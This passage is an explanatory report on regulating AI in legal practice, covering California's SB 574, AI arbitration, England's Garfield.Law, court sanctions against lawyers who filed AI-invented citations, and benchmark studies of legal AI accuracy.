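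A California court would probably adopt something like the narrow reading, although no court can apply the sentence until it takes effect. In *SB 574 Advances* (2026), the law firm Farella Braun + Martel suspected that the ban would do little to deter lawyers from using AI. According to Holland & Hart, another law firm, Wayne Stacy of the Berkeley Center for Law and Technology called the bill largely "duplicative" of existing ethics rules. Holland & Hart replies that a statute is more uniform and easier to enforce. On the narrow reading, Stacy is mostly right about the ban, because the State Bar had already told lawyers that they cannot delegate professional judgment to AI.

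Fraser also asks whether the legislature may make such a rule, since California's courts admit lawyers and regulate their conduct. The section containing the ban sets no penalty of its own, so the State Bar's disciplinary system would presumably enforce it.

The statute's rule on citations is much clearer. A lawyer responsible for a court filing must personally verify every citation in it, including those from colleagues and paralegals. The legislature dropped an earlier requirement that the lawyer also "read" the citations. Holland & Knight thinks verification may still mean confirming that the authority exists, remains good law and supports the point. Whatever the exact standard, a lawyer can't leave this check to an agent, even one that does it better than the lawyer. A judge can sanction breaches, although the lawyer usually gets 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing first.

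The duty to disclose AI use to courts may be broader than lawyers expect because it covers any system that "can generate" synthetic content. According to an Assembly analysis collected in CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026), this definition probably includes AI features built into legal research platforms. If most research platforms have such features, most filings will carry a disclosure, and judges will learn little from it.

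### A stricter rule for arbitrators

Arbitrators are private decision-makers whom the parties to a dispute use instead of a court. SB 574 bars them from delegating any part of their decision-making to generative AI. It also bars them from relying on AI-generated information from outside the case record without first telling the parties and, where practical, letting them comment.

The rule affects an existing product, the AI arbitrator that the American Arbitration Association announced in September 2025. It handles construction disputes between two parties who are willing to have the case decided on documents alone, and both must opt in. The system evaluates the claims and drafts an award. A human arbitrator then reviews the reasoning and can revise the outcome before it becomes final. The association trained the system on more than 1,500 past decisions.

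The law firm Reed Smith concluded that an earlier version of the bill would have barred arbitrations based in California from using this system. The final text probably has the same effect, since evaluating the claims is part of deciding them. The legislature removed a longer list of prohibitions, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had already noted that the list mostly restated the ban on delegation.

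The statute seems to prohibit the system even with a human reviewer and the parties' consent, since it has no exception for either. That rule is hard to defend in a small construction dispute between two companies that both want a cheap, fast answer. The American Arbitration Association opposed the bill unless it was amended, arguing that safeguards should not impede responsible innovation. A stricter rule is easier to justify when one party wrote the arbitration clause and the other, such as a consumer or an employee, had little choice about accepting it. The legislature could have distinguished these cases but did not.

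### Does supervising every step defeat the purpose?

In *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI*, Stephens (2026) argues that rules designed for single outputs do not fit agents. A lawyer who verifies only the final document may miss errors in the agent's intermediate reasoning, but one who retraces every step redoes the work and gains nothing from using the agent. Stephens also asks who the supervising lawyer is when an agent runs a data analysis overnight. Firms might respond by avoiding agents or by quietly ignoring the rules.

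Stephens, who works for the legal technology company Steno, was criticising the March wording of the proposed comment on competence, which the State Bar's committee had already softened in June. But the objection still applies to the State Bar's guidance, which tells lawyers to review and approve all outputs and decisions.

Stephens is right that both extremes fail. Take an agent that sorts 50,000 emails overnight, marks 3,000 as relevant and writes a summary. However carefully the lawyer reads the summary, they won't learn from it that the agent missed an important email among the other 47,000. Reading all 47,000 would make the agent useless. Stephens suggests that regulators might accept thorough verification of the final output as enough, but that check would miss this error.

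A lawyer could instead read a random sample of the rejected emails, review the criteria the agent used, and personally decide the doubtful cases on privilege. The firm could also block the agent from sending anything out until morning. Nobody would then have to watch it overnight, because it couldn't do anything irreversible. The supervising lawyer would be the one who set the task.

It may be better to require a lawyer's approval only for actions that would be hard to undo, rather than for every step. Approving two actions a day takes little time. If the agent asks for approval sixty times a day, the lawyer may start approving without reading, and the firm's records will show more supervision than took place.

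### Garfield.Law and the English approach

In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates most law firms in England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law, the first firm there to provide legal services through AI. Garfield.Law helps small businesses recover unpaid debts through the small claims process, which generally covers claims of up to £10,000. Its system writes reminder letters and formal demands and prepares the court documents. Press reports put the price of a simple reminder at about £2.

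Under the reported conditions, the system may not propose case law, which removes the best-known type of hallucination, and it takes a step only after the client approves it. The firm planned to have a solicitor check every output at first and move to sampling later. Named solicitors remain accountable for the work.

Client approval is a weaker safeguard than a lawyer's review, but it suits debt recovery better than most legal tasks. A business owner knows whether a customer owes £900 and whether the invoice went out in March, probably better than a solicitor. The owner can't judge whether a legal argument is sound, but has less need to do so because the system is barred from proposing case law. The same design would work badly for a divorce or a dismissal, where clients often don't know which facts matter.

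None of these conditions sets a maximum error rate. The regulator's approval therefore shows that it found the design acceptable, not that the letters are accurate. The most useful evidence on the firm's record would be how often its solicitors corrected the sampled outputs, and how often courts rejected its claims for errors a solicitor would have caught.

A California lawyer would take a considerable risk by copying the model. Once lawyers check only a sample of the legal demands, some go out that no lawyer has read, which comes close to "fully handing over core legal work". The lawyer could argue that designing the system and sampling its outputs amounts to meaningful supervision, but SB 574 does not clearly settle whether it does.

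### Who do these rules protect?

Supporters of strict rules want a person to be answerable for legal work no matter how rarely the AI makes mistakes. A client who loses a case through bad advice can complain about their lawyer, sue them, and perhaps see them lose their licence, but can do none of this to software. A low error rate also does little for the client who receives the bad advice and, without legal training, may never find out. Senator Thomas Umberg, who wrote SB 574, described it as protecting people who receive legal services.

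Opponents argue that such rules mainly protect lawyers from competition, and that AI should be compared with the help people would otherwise get, which is often none. No lawyer can profitably spend two hours on a £300 debt, so if a lawyer must read every letter, the creditor may get no letter rather than a better one. The governor's office gave this argument some support by announcing the ban on delegation under the heading "Protecting workers", next to rules on layoffs and workplace surveillance. However, the registered supporters at the July hearing were a privacy group, a labour union and a technology advocacy group, not lawyers' organisations.

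SB 574 also regulates lawyers, not the public. Someone who can't afford a lawyer can still ask a general chatbot for advice, with nobody answerable for the result. A lawyer who offered the same person a cheap AI service, carried insurance and checked a sample of the AI's work might be breaking the law. A rule meant to guarantee accountability could therefore push people towards chatbots that nobody is accountable for.

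The example of Garfield.Law suggests that the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Its solicitors are answerable for every letter, including those they haven't read, much as a doctor is answerable for vaccinations given under a standing order. So lawyers can be answerable for work without checking all of it first. The stronger reason to check work in advance is that some errors can't be corrected afterwards, whoever is to blame.

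Lawyers can also use AI to help more people without letting it act alone. Melnitsky (2026), in *New Guidelines for Using AI To Aid Civil Legal Service Organizations*, reports that New York's bar adopted recommendations in January on using AI to make civil legal aid groups more productive and cut their administrative work. This approach keeps a lawyer on every case, but lawyers' time still limits how many people it can help.

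The access argument seems strongest for small money claims, where a bad letter does a creditor little harm and the realistic alternative is to write off the debt. It is weaker for a tenant facing eviction, who may be just as unable to pay a lawyer. If an agent misses the deadline to respond, the tenant could lose their home before anyone reviews a sample of its work.

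## What have courts punished when lawyers filed invented citations?

Judges have mostly punished lawyers for signing filings without verifying the authorities they cited, and for misleading the court after someone noticed the invented citations. They have rarely considered whether using AI was a sensible choice.

Courts have imposed many of the sanctions under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Under the rule, a lawyer who presents a document to a federal court certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, they believe its legal claims have support in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it. Federal courts also have inherent power to punish abuse of the judicial process.

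### Mata v. Avianca

In 2022 Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a serving cart had struck his knee on a flight. Avianca replied that he had sued too late. Mata's law firm had limited access to federal cases through its research subscription, so one of its lawyers asked ChatGPT for decisions showing that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline, and ChatGPT made them up. That lawyer could not practise in the federal court, so a colleague of more than 25 years signed and filed the document citing them on 1 March 2023. The colleague had read it for flow and grammar but had not looked at any of the cases.

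According to Judge Castel's 2023 opinion in *Mata v. Avianca*, Avianca's lawyers told the court two weeks after the filing that they could not find most of the cases, but Mata's lawyers withdrew nothing. When Castel ordered them to produce the decisions, they filed excerpts that ChatGPT had also written. By then, the lawyer who did the research had looked for one of the cases and failed to find it. The lawyer who signed the filing got extra time by falsely claiming to be on vacation, which hid his colleague's role. Neither admitted that ChatGPT was the source until 25 May.

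The two lawyers and their firm had to pay $5,000 between them, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such decisions. They also had to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. Castel found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith by making false statements and avoiding obvious warning signs. He wrote that the record would look quite different if they had admitted in March what they had done. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool.

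Castel attached one of the invented opinions to his order as an example. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis both added the full text of that opinion to their research services, with links to other fake cases, and removed it within days.

### Who has to do the checking?

Since Mata, lawyers have relied on staff, other lawyers and more AI to check their filings, and judges have had to decide whether any of these is enough.

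In the Sixth Circuit case *United States v. Farris* (2026), a publicly funded lawyer represented a man appealing his sentence for a drug crime. A staff member uploaded court documents to CoCounsel, an AI product that Westlaw's owner sells to lawyers, and the lawyer spent six hours adding to the draft it produced. Every authority in the brief was real, but three quotations did not appear in the sources. The brief also misdescribed two cases, and said that one of them had reversed a kind of sentence increase that it had upheld. The judges became suspicious when they saw the brief's file name, "CoCounsel Skill Results".

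The court held that six hours of work on a draft didn't count as verification, because the lawyer never adequately compared the draft with the cases. It also held that he should not have relied on staff, "rather than himself or another attorney", to supervise the AI's work. This wording seems to allow a second lawyer to do the checking. California's SB 574 is stricter because it requires the lawyer responsible for the filing to verify every citation personally.

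In June 2026 Judge Sharion Aycock dealt with invented citations filed by both sides in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a dispute over a lawyer's fees in the Northern District of Mississippi. Each side had an out-of-state lawyer who wrote the briefs and a Mississippi lawyer, known as local counsel, who also signed them. Both drafters used AI and did not verify the results. Neither local lawyer knew about the AI. One discussed the substance of the drafts with her co-counsel but did not look up the citations, and the other let his co-counsel add his signature to filings he hadn't read.

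Aycock sanctioned all four. Quoting an earlier decision, she wrote that the duty to check "cannot be outsourced to technology or delegated to co-counsel", and she called the case a prime example of the risk of acting as a "rubberstamp". She found the local lawyers careless but not dishonest. Each paid $1,000 and lost the case, although both had admitted fault and reported themselves to the state bar. The drafters paid $2,500 and $3,500, and she barred them from appearing in her district for two years.

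A Delaware magistrate judge was more lenient with local counsel in November 2026, as reported in Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The judge found that three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The local lawyer said he had received the brief at the last minute, but he took responsibility for its errors. A late draft is a weak excuse, because a lawyer without time to check a brief can refuse to sign it. Taking responsibility is a better reason for leniency, but the Mississippi lawyers did that too.

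In *Withers* and in Delaware, the signer had a duty to check the brief even when another licensed lawyer had written it. The courts differed only on how much to punish a signer who trusted a colleague. This duty is stricter than the supervision rules for paralegals and junior staff, which let a lawyer adjust the amount of review to the person and the task.

In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, a New York trademark case that a toy company brought against several online sellers, 14 of the 60 cases cited in one seller's brief were fictitious. When Judge Failla asked how this had happened, the seller's lawyer testified that he had put the brief through three rounds of review by AI programs, which had introduced errors that he mistook for corrections. Failla did not believe this explanation. She thought the AI had invented the cases and nobody had verified them. The lawyer agreed that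 he had not fully checked the citations himself.

Software could do part of this job properly. A program that looks up each citation in a legal database would catch a case that doesn't exist because, unlike a chatbot that only rereads the brief, it uses an independent source. But neither would satisfy Failla, who treats reading the underlying case as essential. Federal appeals judges in New York had already ruled that lawyers must at least read the authorities they rely on.

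### How much does candour help?

Judges often say they would have given a more honest lawyer a lighter penalty. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, a February 2026 decision, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, found 16 invented quotations and five serious misrepresentations in a single reply brief. The lawyer first told the court she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases" and did not mention AI. When the court asked further questions, she named several legal research sites and admitted using AI, but only to organise her arguments and shorten paragraphs. The judges did not believe her. They searched the case summaries on the free sites she had named and found none of the quotations. Chief Judge Elrod (2026) fined her $2,500 and wrote that the penalty would probably have been smaller if she had accepted responsibility.

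The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reasoned the same way in *Lnu v. Blanche* on 3 June 2026. Two immigration lawyers had asked to correct their brief without disclosing that they had used AI. According to Vaquill, a legal data company, the court wrote that lesser sanctions might have been enough if the lawyers had disclosed this and apologised. In August, a Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in one lawyer's filings. The Law360 Pulse headline, *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*, suggests that his attitude counted against him.

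| Case | What the lawyers did once challenged | Penalty on the lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata*, New York, 2023 | Stood by the fake cases for ten weeks | $5,000 between two lawyers and their firm; letters to the client and judges |
| *Flycatcher*, New York, 2026 | Filed more false citations and gave evasive testimony | Later, nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who exposed the errors |
| *Fletcher*, Texas, 2026 | Blamed public websites, then partly admitted using AI | $2,500 |
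| *Farris*, Kentucky, 2026 | Admitted everything in the first response | No pay for the appeal; removal from the case; referral for possible discipline |
| *Lnu*, western states, 2026 | Asked to correct the brief without disclosing AI use | $2,500 each; six-month suspension from that court |
| *Withers*, Mississippi, 2026, drafters | Admitted using AI; one pleaded ignorance and the other played down the errors | $2,500 and $3,500; two-year bar from the district; referral for discipline |
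| *Withers*, local counsel | Admitted fault and reported themselves to the bar | $1,000 each; removal from the case; referral for discipline |

The penalties only partly match what the judges say about candour. The Kentucky lawyer was fully honest and had no disciplinary record in 40 years, but he lost his fee, his client and possibly his standing with the court. The Texas lawyer misled the court, had been sanctioned before in another case, and paid $2,500. Some of the difference arose because the Kentucky lawyer was working for a criminal defendant at public expense. But a lawyer deciding whether to confess could not predict much from these cases. The stronger reason to confess quickly is that each evasive answer can become a separate offence, as it did in *Mata*.

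Courts emphasise honesty partly because of the legal test. In New York's federal courts, a judge who raises the issue without a request from the other side must find subjective bad faith before imposing sanctions, so lies are important evidence. In the federal courts that Elrod's court covers, including Mississippi's, a lawyer can breach Rule 11 simply by failing to make reasonable checks, and good intentions are no defence. A careless but truthful lawyer is therefore safer in New York than in Mississippi. Aycock went further against the two drafters, ruling that relying on AI output without verifying it was enough by itself to support a finding of bad faith.

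### Does it matter which tool the lawyer used?

The Sixth Circuit gave the Kentucky lawyer no credit for choosing a product made for lawyers. Its judges wrote that the risk of inaccuracy remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". The ABA's Formal Opinion 512 treats the fact that a tool was designed for legal practice as a reason to check less, but these judges would have little sympathy for a lawyer who relied on that passage for a court brief.

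A poor choice of tool can make things worse, however. The city's drafter in *Withers* used research software built for the states where her firm usually worked, and Aycock found that she knew Mississippi was not one of them. Her firm also had a written policy requiring lawyers to verify the software's output, and most of the training courses she attended in 2025 had covered AI. Aycock treated the policy and the courses as evidence that the drafter understood the risk and ignored it. So a firm that doesn't follow its own good policy may be in a worse position than one that never thought about the problem. But having no policy did not help the other drafter. She claimed not to know what a hallucinated case was, and Aycock did not believe her.

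The city's drafter also argued that her statements of law were correct even though the cases were fake. Aycock rejected this and adopted an Alabama judge's description of such accuracy as "pure luck". There is good reason to refuse lighter sanctions on this ground, because they would encourage confident lawyers to skip checking. Even when the statement of law is correct, a fake citation also makes the other side search for a case that doesn't exist.

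At least one court has excused a lawyer for relying on a trusted source. In a January 2026 case against Google in California, a lawyer's declaration cited a Wisconsin criminal case that did not exist. Charlotin records that the citation came from the research service Bloomberg Law, and that the court refused to impose sanctions because the lawyer had been neither reckless nor dishonest. The ruling is hard to reconcile with a strict duty to read every case. But the case involved a single citation, and lawyers have had far more reason to trust an established research service than a chatbot.

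### When the client pays for the lawyer's mistake

The lawyer in *Flycatcher* kept making the same mistake after Failla warned him. His response to her first order attributed a quotation to the *Mata* decision that came from a law firm's article about the case. He then submitted a proposed reply brief that cited another nonexistent case, although the correct one was in the other side's papers and in his own earlier letter. Failla wrote that he gave "many answers, only a few of which were true" at the hearing.

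In February 2026, a judge struck a client's papers because its lawyer had filed invented citations. She entered default judgment against the client, which lost without a ruling on its arguments. Judges in her court reserve this penalty for extreme cases. They weigh whether the lawyer acted in bad faith, how much the misconduct harmed the other side, whether it was part of a pattern, whether anyone corrected it and whether it is likely to happen again. According to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*, the judge later ordered the lawyer to pay the lawyers who had uncovered the errors, after he gave them the "runaround" over the money.

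The default judgment is hard on a client that probably had no idea how its lawyer did research. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) suggests that the client's remedy is presumably a malpractice suit against the lawyer. The client would have to pay a second lawyer and, usually, prove that a competent lawyer would have got a better result in the original case. Judge Failla could have fined the lawyer or removed him from the case instead, but two warnings had not worked, and the other side had spent months dealing with unreliable briefs.

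Clients are also harmed when a judge removes their lawyers. Aycock had already cancelled the trial set for March when she gave the parties 60 days to find new lawyers. She would dismiss the plaintiff's case if he neither found a lawyer nor chose to represent himself. She acknowledged the hardship but decided the seriousness of the misconduct outweighed it. In Kentucky, the defendant had to wait for a new lawyer to file new briefs about his prison sentence.

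The lawyer pays a fine, often a few thousand dollars, while the client may lose the case, which complicates the idea that a licensed professional answers for delegated work. In *Withers*, the city had no part in the mistake and could not have detected it, but still needed a new lawyer.

### New rules from the courts

Some courts have written rules about AI, while others consider the old ones sufficient. Elrod's court proposed requiring lawyers to certify either that they had used no generative AI or that a human had checked its text for accuracy. It received 13 public comments, many arguing that existing rules already covered the problem, so it dropped the proposal and posted a reminder on its website instead.

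New York's state courts adopted Part 161, which took effect on 1 June 2026. According to the New York State Bar Association's *New Rule Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the rule lets lawyers use AI to prepare court papers without disclosing it. They must carefully review the paper and "independently ensure" that it contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material. Individual judges may adopt a model rule, write their own or add nothing, so a lawyer who appears before several judges may face several sets of rules.

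Part 161 fits the court decisions well because it regulates the filing, not the tool. Its phrase "other material" is also useful because a rule about citations alone would not cover invented testimony. In September 2026, New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer over a murder appeal in which ChatGPT had invented police testimony, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. Florida's Supreme Court adopted a narrower rule in May that requires filers to verify that legal authorities exist and that they have cited them accurately.

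### Judges' own mistakes

Judges' staff have made similar errors. In July 2025 Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey withdrew a decision in a securities lawsuit after a defence lawyer pointed out that it contained false quotations and misstated the outcomes of cases. The same month, Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi replaced an order that had paused a state law against diversity programmes. The original order named people who were not parties to the case and quoted words that were not in the law.

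The judges explained themselves in letters to Senator Charles Grassley, who published them that October. In New Jersey an intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, against the judge's policy. In Mississippi a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. Both judges said the drafts had reached the public docket before their usual review. Wingate's office has since required a second clerk to review each draft and attach printed copies of the cited cases.

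Rule 11 applies to lawyers and parties, not judges, and neither judge paid a fine. Both quickly withdrew the faulty documents, but they did not explain the errors until three months later, in reply to a senator's questions. That was not very candid by the standard courts apply to lawyers. Their errors are also arguably more serious than a lawyer's, because an opponent can challenge a false citation in a brief before anyone relies on it, while a court order takes effect as soon as the judge issues it.

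### What the counts show

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains the most widely used list of these cases. It includes decisions from many countries in which a court did more than mention AI use in passing and found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, along with a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The list had 912 entries in late January 2026 and 1,455 on 17 May. By 10 October it had 2,184, of which 1,492 were from the United States.

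Vaquill counted the American entries in the database's file and found 885 involving people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. Those involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

Many entries are not sanctions, and courts often just issued a warning. Of the 587 entries for lawyers, 116 record a professional sanction and 158 record a payment of more than a dollar. The median of those payments was $3,000. The largest was about $110,000, in an Oregon case where the court found that the lawyers had tried to cover up the problem by deleting fake cases but leaving the legal claims in place.

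In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn of Stanford looked up the lawyers behind the filings in 114 American cases dated between June 2023 and early October 2025. Of the 129 firms and government offices involved, half were solo practices and another 40% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. Only two had more than 1,000 lawyers. The lawyer at fault represented the plaintiff in 56% of the cases and the defendant in 31%. Five lawyers appeared in more than one case, and one of them misused AI in four cases within 30 days.

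Pfefferkorn suggests that overworked lawyers with little support are the most tempted by these tools. This is plausible and fits *Mata*, where the firm lacked a full research subscription. But she describes the American legal profession as dominated by small practices, so they would probably account for most of the cases even if every firm made mistakes at the same rate. To show that small firms make mistakes at a higher rate, we would need to know what share of AI-assisted filings they produce. Large firms may also have more colleagues to catch an error before it reaches a judge.

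Her figures on tools have a similar weakness. Only 34 of the 114 cases named a tool, and 18 of those involved ChatGPT. In Vaquill's more recent count, about 57 of the 117 entries that name a tool involve ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 involve products sold to lawyers. ChatGPT may lead because it makes more mistakes, because more lawyers use it, or because lawyers who use it are more willing to name it.

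### What the counts cannot show

Nobody knows how many court filings lawyers prepare with AI, so the 361 entries can't be converted into a rate. If lawyers had filed 100,000 AI-assisted briefs in that period, the entries would amount to about 0.4% of them, and if they had filed two million, about 0.02%. Both figures would leave out mistakes that went unnoticed, so neither would be an error rate.

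An error enters the database only if the lawyer misses it, an opponent or judge notices it, the judge writes about it, and Charlotin finds the decision. More careless use of AI, more AI use of every kind, and judges who now look for fakes have probably all contributed to the rise in entries since 2024. Entries could rise even as the tools improved, if use grew faster than accuracy.

The database also over-represents errors that are easy to prove. Anyone can look up a citation and find that the case doesn't exist, but to find a misread case, somebody has to read the decision and understand the argument, and the two sides may honestly disagree about what the decision means. Elrod noted that the errors are now often false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases, which are harder to recognise than invented cases. The Kentucky brief contained only errors of this type, and the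 judges first suspected it because of a file name. If AI tools stop inventing cases but continue to misdescribe real ones, the number of entries could fall while briefs remain just as unreliable.

Omissions are even harder to catch. A brief that misses the best precedent contains nothing false, and the other side has no reason to point out a case that would hurt its own client. Legal work that never goes to court is almost entirely absent from the list. If AI leaves an exit clause out of a contract summary, as in the example of the 400 supply contracts, no opponent looks for the mistake and no judge writes about it.

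## How reliable is AI at legal work, task by task?

Researchers can measure how often AI gets legal work wrong by giving it tasks whose answers they already know. Court cases can't show this error rate. In tests from 2025, the best AI tools outscored lawyers at answering questions about documents and on most legal research questions, while lawyers did better at editing contracts and multi-step research. Tools designed for lawyers were not consistently more accurate than other AI tools.

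### Four kinds of error

Suppose a tenant's lawyer asks an AI tool whether the client may stop paying rent until the landlord repairs the boiler. The answer could go wrong in four ways.

| Error | In the boiler case | Does looking up the citation find it? | Does reading the cited source find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented authority | The tool cites a case that no court decided. | Yes | Yes |
| Misdescribed authority | The tool cites a real case as a win for the tenant, but the tenant lost. | No | Usually |
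| Omission | The tool leaves out a statute that makes tenants give written notice first. | No | Only by luck |
| Wrong judgment | The tool finds all the right law and advises withholding rent, although the client is two months behind and the landlord wants an excuse to evict. | No | No |

A lawyer who reports having "checked the citations" may have done only the quick lookup, which finds invented cases and little else.

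Misdescribed authority takes several forms. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) classified the errors in real court filings, distinguishing wrong page numbers, altered quotations and misstatements of what a court decided. Citing a real case can also fail the client if the case comes from the wrong state or a later court overruled it. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that evaluations should count such failures as hallucinations too.

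Omissions are the hardest errors to find by review. Williams, who works for a New York appeals court, argues in *From Process to Evidence* (2026) that reviewing the output can't reveal them even in principle, because nothing in the text points to what is missing. That is slightly too strong, since a lawyer who handles boiler disputes every week would see that the notice statute was missing, but that lawyer also needs the research least.

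### The Stanford study

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, spring 2024), which the ABA cited in Formal Opinion 512, tested four AI tools on 202 legal questions. The tools were Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters products (Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI), and GPT-4, a general model with no database to search. The researchers registered the questions publicly before the tests, so they couldn't keep only the ones the tools got wrong. Of the questions, 80 concerned general doctrine, 70 concerned law that varies by place or had changed, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 rested on a false premise.

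The study counted an answer as hallucinated if it was incorrect or cited a source that did not support it. This definition covers more than invented material, but it mostly excludes omissions, because an incomplete answer still counted as correct if it contained nothing false.

Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of the questions and answered 65% accurately. Westlaw's tool hallucinated on 33% and answered 42% accurately. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI but gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions. All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4, but Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI also answered fewer questions, and the answers they gave were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

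Many of the errors involved real cases. Westlaw's tool cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the Court had held. Another answer described Nebraska's highest court as reversing the US Supreme Court, which no state court can do. A lawyer who looked up *Robers* would find a real decision with the right name and volume, and would have to read it to see the problem.

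The study had no human baseline, so it doesn't show how often a lawyer would have erred on the same questions. It also predates the main current products, Lexis's Protégé (January 2025) and Westlaw's CoCounsel (August 2025), according to LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026). Thomson Reuters maintained that its internal tests showed lower error rates for the Westlaw tool, according to TaxProf Blog.

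### Legal research since 2024

*VLAIR*, an October 2025 report on legal research, presents tests by the AI testing company Vals AI of three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT with web search. Large law firms supplied 200 questions with model answers. Lawyers from a US firm answered the same questions within two weeks, using any resources except generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians scored each response without knowing who or what had produced it.

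The legal products scored 78% to 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80%. On a combined score that also included citations and presentation, the AI products scored 74% to 78% and the lawyers 69%. These are averages with partial credit, so 80% doesn't mean one answer in five was wrong.

The AI products beat the lawyers on 150 of the questions, by an average of 31 points, but the lawyers had fewer scores of zero. Vals AI thinks the lawyers lost marks for brevity, since their answers were often correct but left out points the firms expected. A professional deciding whether to skip checking the AI's work should probably care more about the zeros than the average. Some of the AI zeros may reflect technical failures, though, and a missing answer is easy to notice.

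Vendors could withdraw from Vals AI's legal research benchmark before publication, which tends to make the remaining products look better. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that all the market leaders were missing. Vals AI discloses that at least one participant is its customer.

Scores fell by an average of 14 points when a question involved more than one jurisdiction. Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, tested this type of work on a much larger scale, with 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance law. They took the answers from a survey that US Department of Labor attorneys spend six months compiling each year.

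Westlaw's survey tool got 58% of its answers right and Lexis+ AI 64%, where always answering "yes" would have scored 50%. Lexis+ AI found only 29% of the provisions it should have, while Westlaw's tool found 91% but was wrong in half of its "yes" answers. A lawyer can correct a false "yes" by reading the statute it cites, but has no statute to check after a false "no". Lexis+ AI also changed its answer on 12 of 24 questions when the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all fifty.

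The researchers' own tool, STARA, got 83% right. They checked the 181 provisions it appeared to have wrongly reported and found that 135 were real ones the attorneys had missed. Correcting the answers raised STARA's accuracy to 92%. The researchers did not correct the commercial tools' scores in the same way, so 83% is the fairer figure for comparison. The omissions also give a rough human baseline, since they mean the attorneys got at least 8% of the questions wrong after six months of work.

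### Working with documents and contracts

In February 2025 Vals AI published an earlier report on seven other tasks. Law firms supplied the questions, and lawyers from Cognia, a legal services company, served as the baseline. Software graded the answers against reference answers. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025) gives the scores.

The tools did best at answering questions about a document, averaging 80.2%. Harvey, one of the tools, scored 94.8%, against 70.1% for the lawyers. All the tools beat the lawyers at summarising documents, although the best score was only 77.2%. Harvey and the lawyers tied at 80.2% on building a chronology of events. The lawyers did best at redlining (marking proposed changes on a contract), with 79.7%. They also did better at multi-step research in EDGAR, the US government's database of company filings, scoring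 70.1% against 55.2% for the only tool that entered.

These scores depend heavily on the questions. Experienced public defenders loaded relevant briefs into NotebookLM, a tool that answers from documents the user supplies, and asked it 100 questions. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) reports problems with 66% of the answers, including a failure to deal with nuanced legal context. Harvey's test also used supplied documents, but the defenders' questions probably required more legal interpretation than the law firms' did.

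Contract review involves finding a clause and reporting what it says. In a test on 510 contracts, *LegalHalluLens* (2026) found that four models were 86% to 89% accurate at deciding whether a clause was present, but they misreported the content of 51% to 57% of the clauses they correctly detected. That rate doesn't show how many of the errors would matter to a client. Still, a lawyer who tests only whether the tool finds the exit clause could miss that it often gets the notice period wrong.

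*When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) tested how often four AI systems missed debt covenants in companies' annual reports. Debt covenants are promises to a lender, such as keeping borrowing below a set multiple of earnings. When all four systems reported a numerical threshold, a full reading confirmed it in 138 of 140 reports. When all four reported none, a full reading found a threshold in 16 of 220 reports. The paper estimates that all four systems missed the threshold in about one in eight of the reports that had one. Checking the same documents with a second AI tool is therefore a weaker safeguard than it seems, because the tools tend to miss the same things. Other AI models did the full reading, so the true numbers could differ.

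Companies that sell legal AI run some of the contract tests themselves. Lewis (2026), in *What Legal AI Benchmarks Reveal That Model Names Don't*, announced a comparison of 11 models over 3,282 contract reviews. Lewis is the chief executive of LegalOn, which released the comparison.

### Drafting with AI

The best evidence on drafting comes from a randomised trial of people working with AI (Michigan Law Quadrangle, 2025). Each of 127 law students completed six tasks that practising lawyers had helped develop, such as drafting a contract, writing to a client and analysing a complaint. They did two tasks without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview, and two with Vincent AI, a tool that searches legal sources. The researchers randomised which tool each student used for which task.

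*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) found that both tools significantly improved the quality of the students' work. Productivity rose by 50% to 130% on five of the six tasks. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), an earlier trial with GPT-4, had found large gains in speed but only slight and uneven gains in quality. Two law firms and two law schools funded the 2026 trial, and the toolmakers provided free access but no money.

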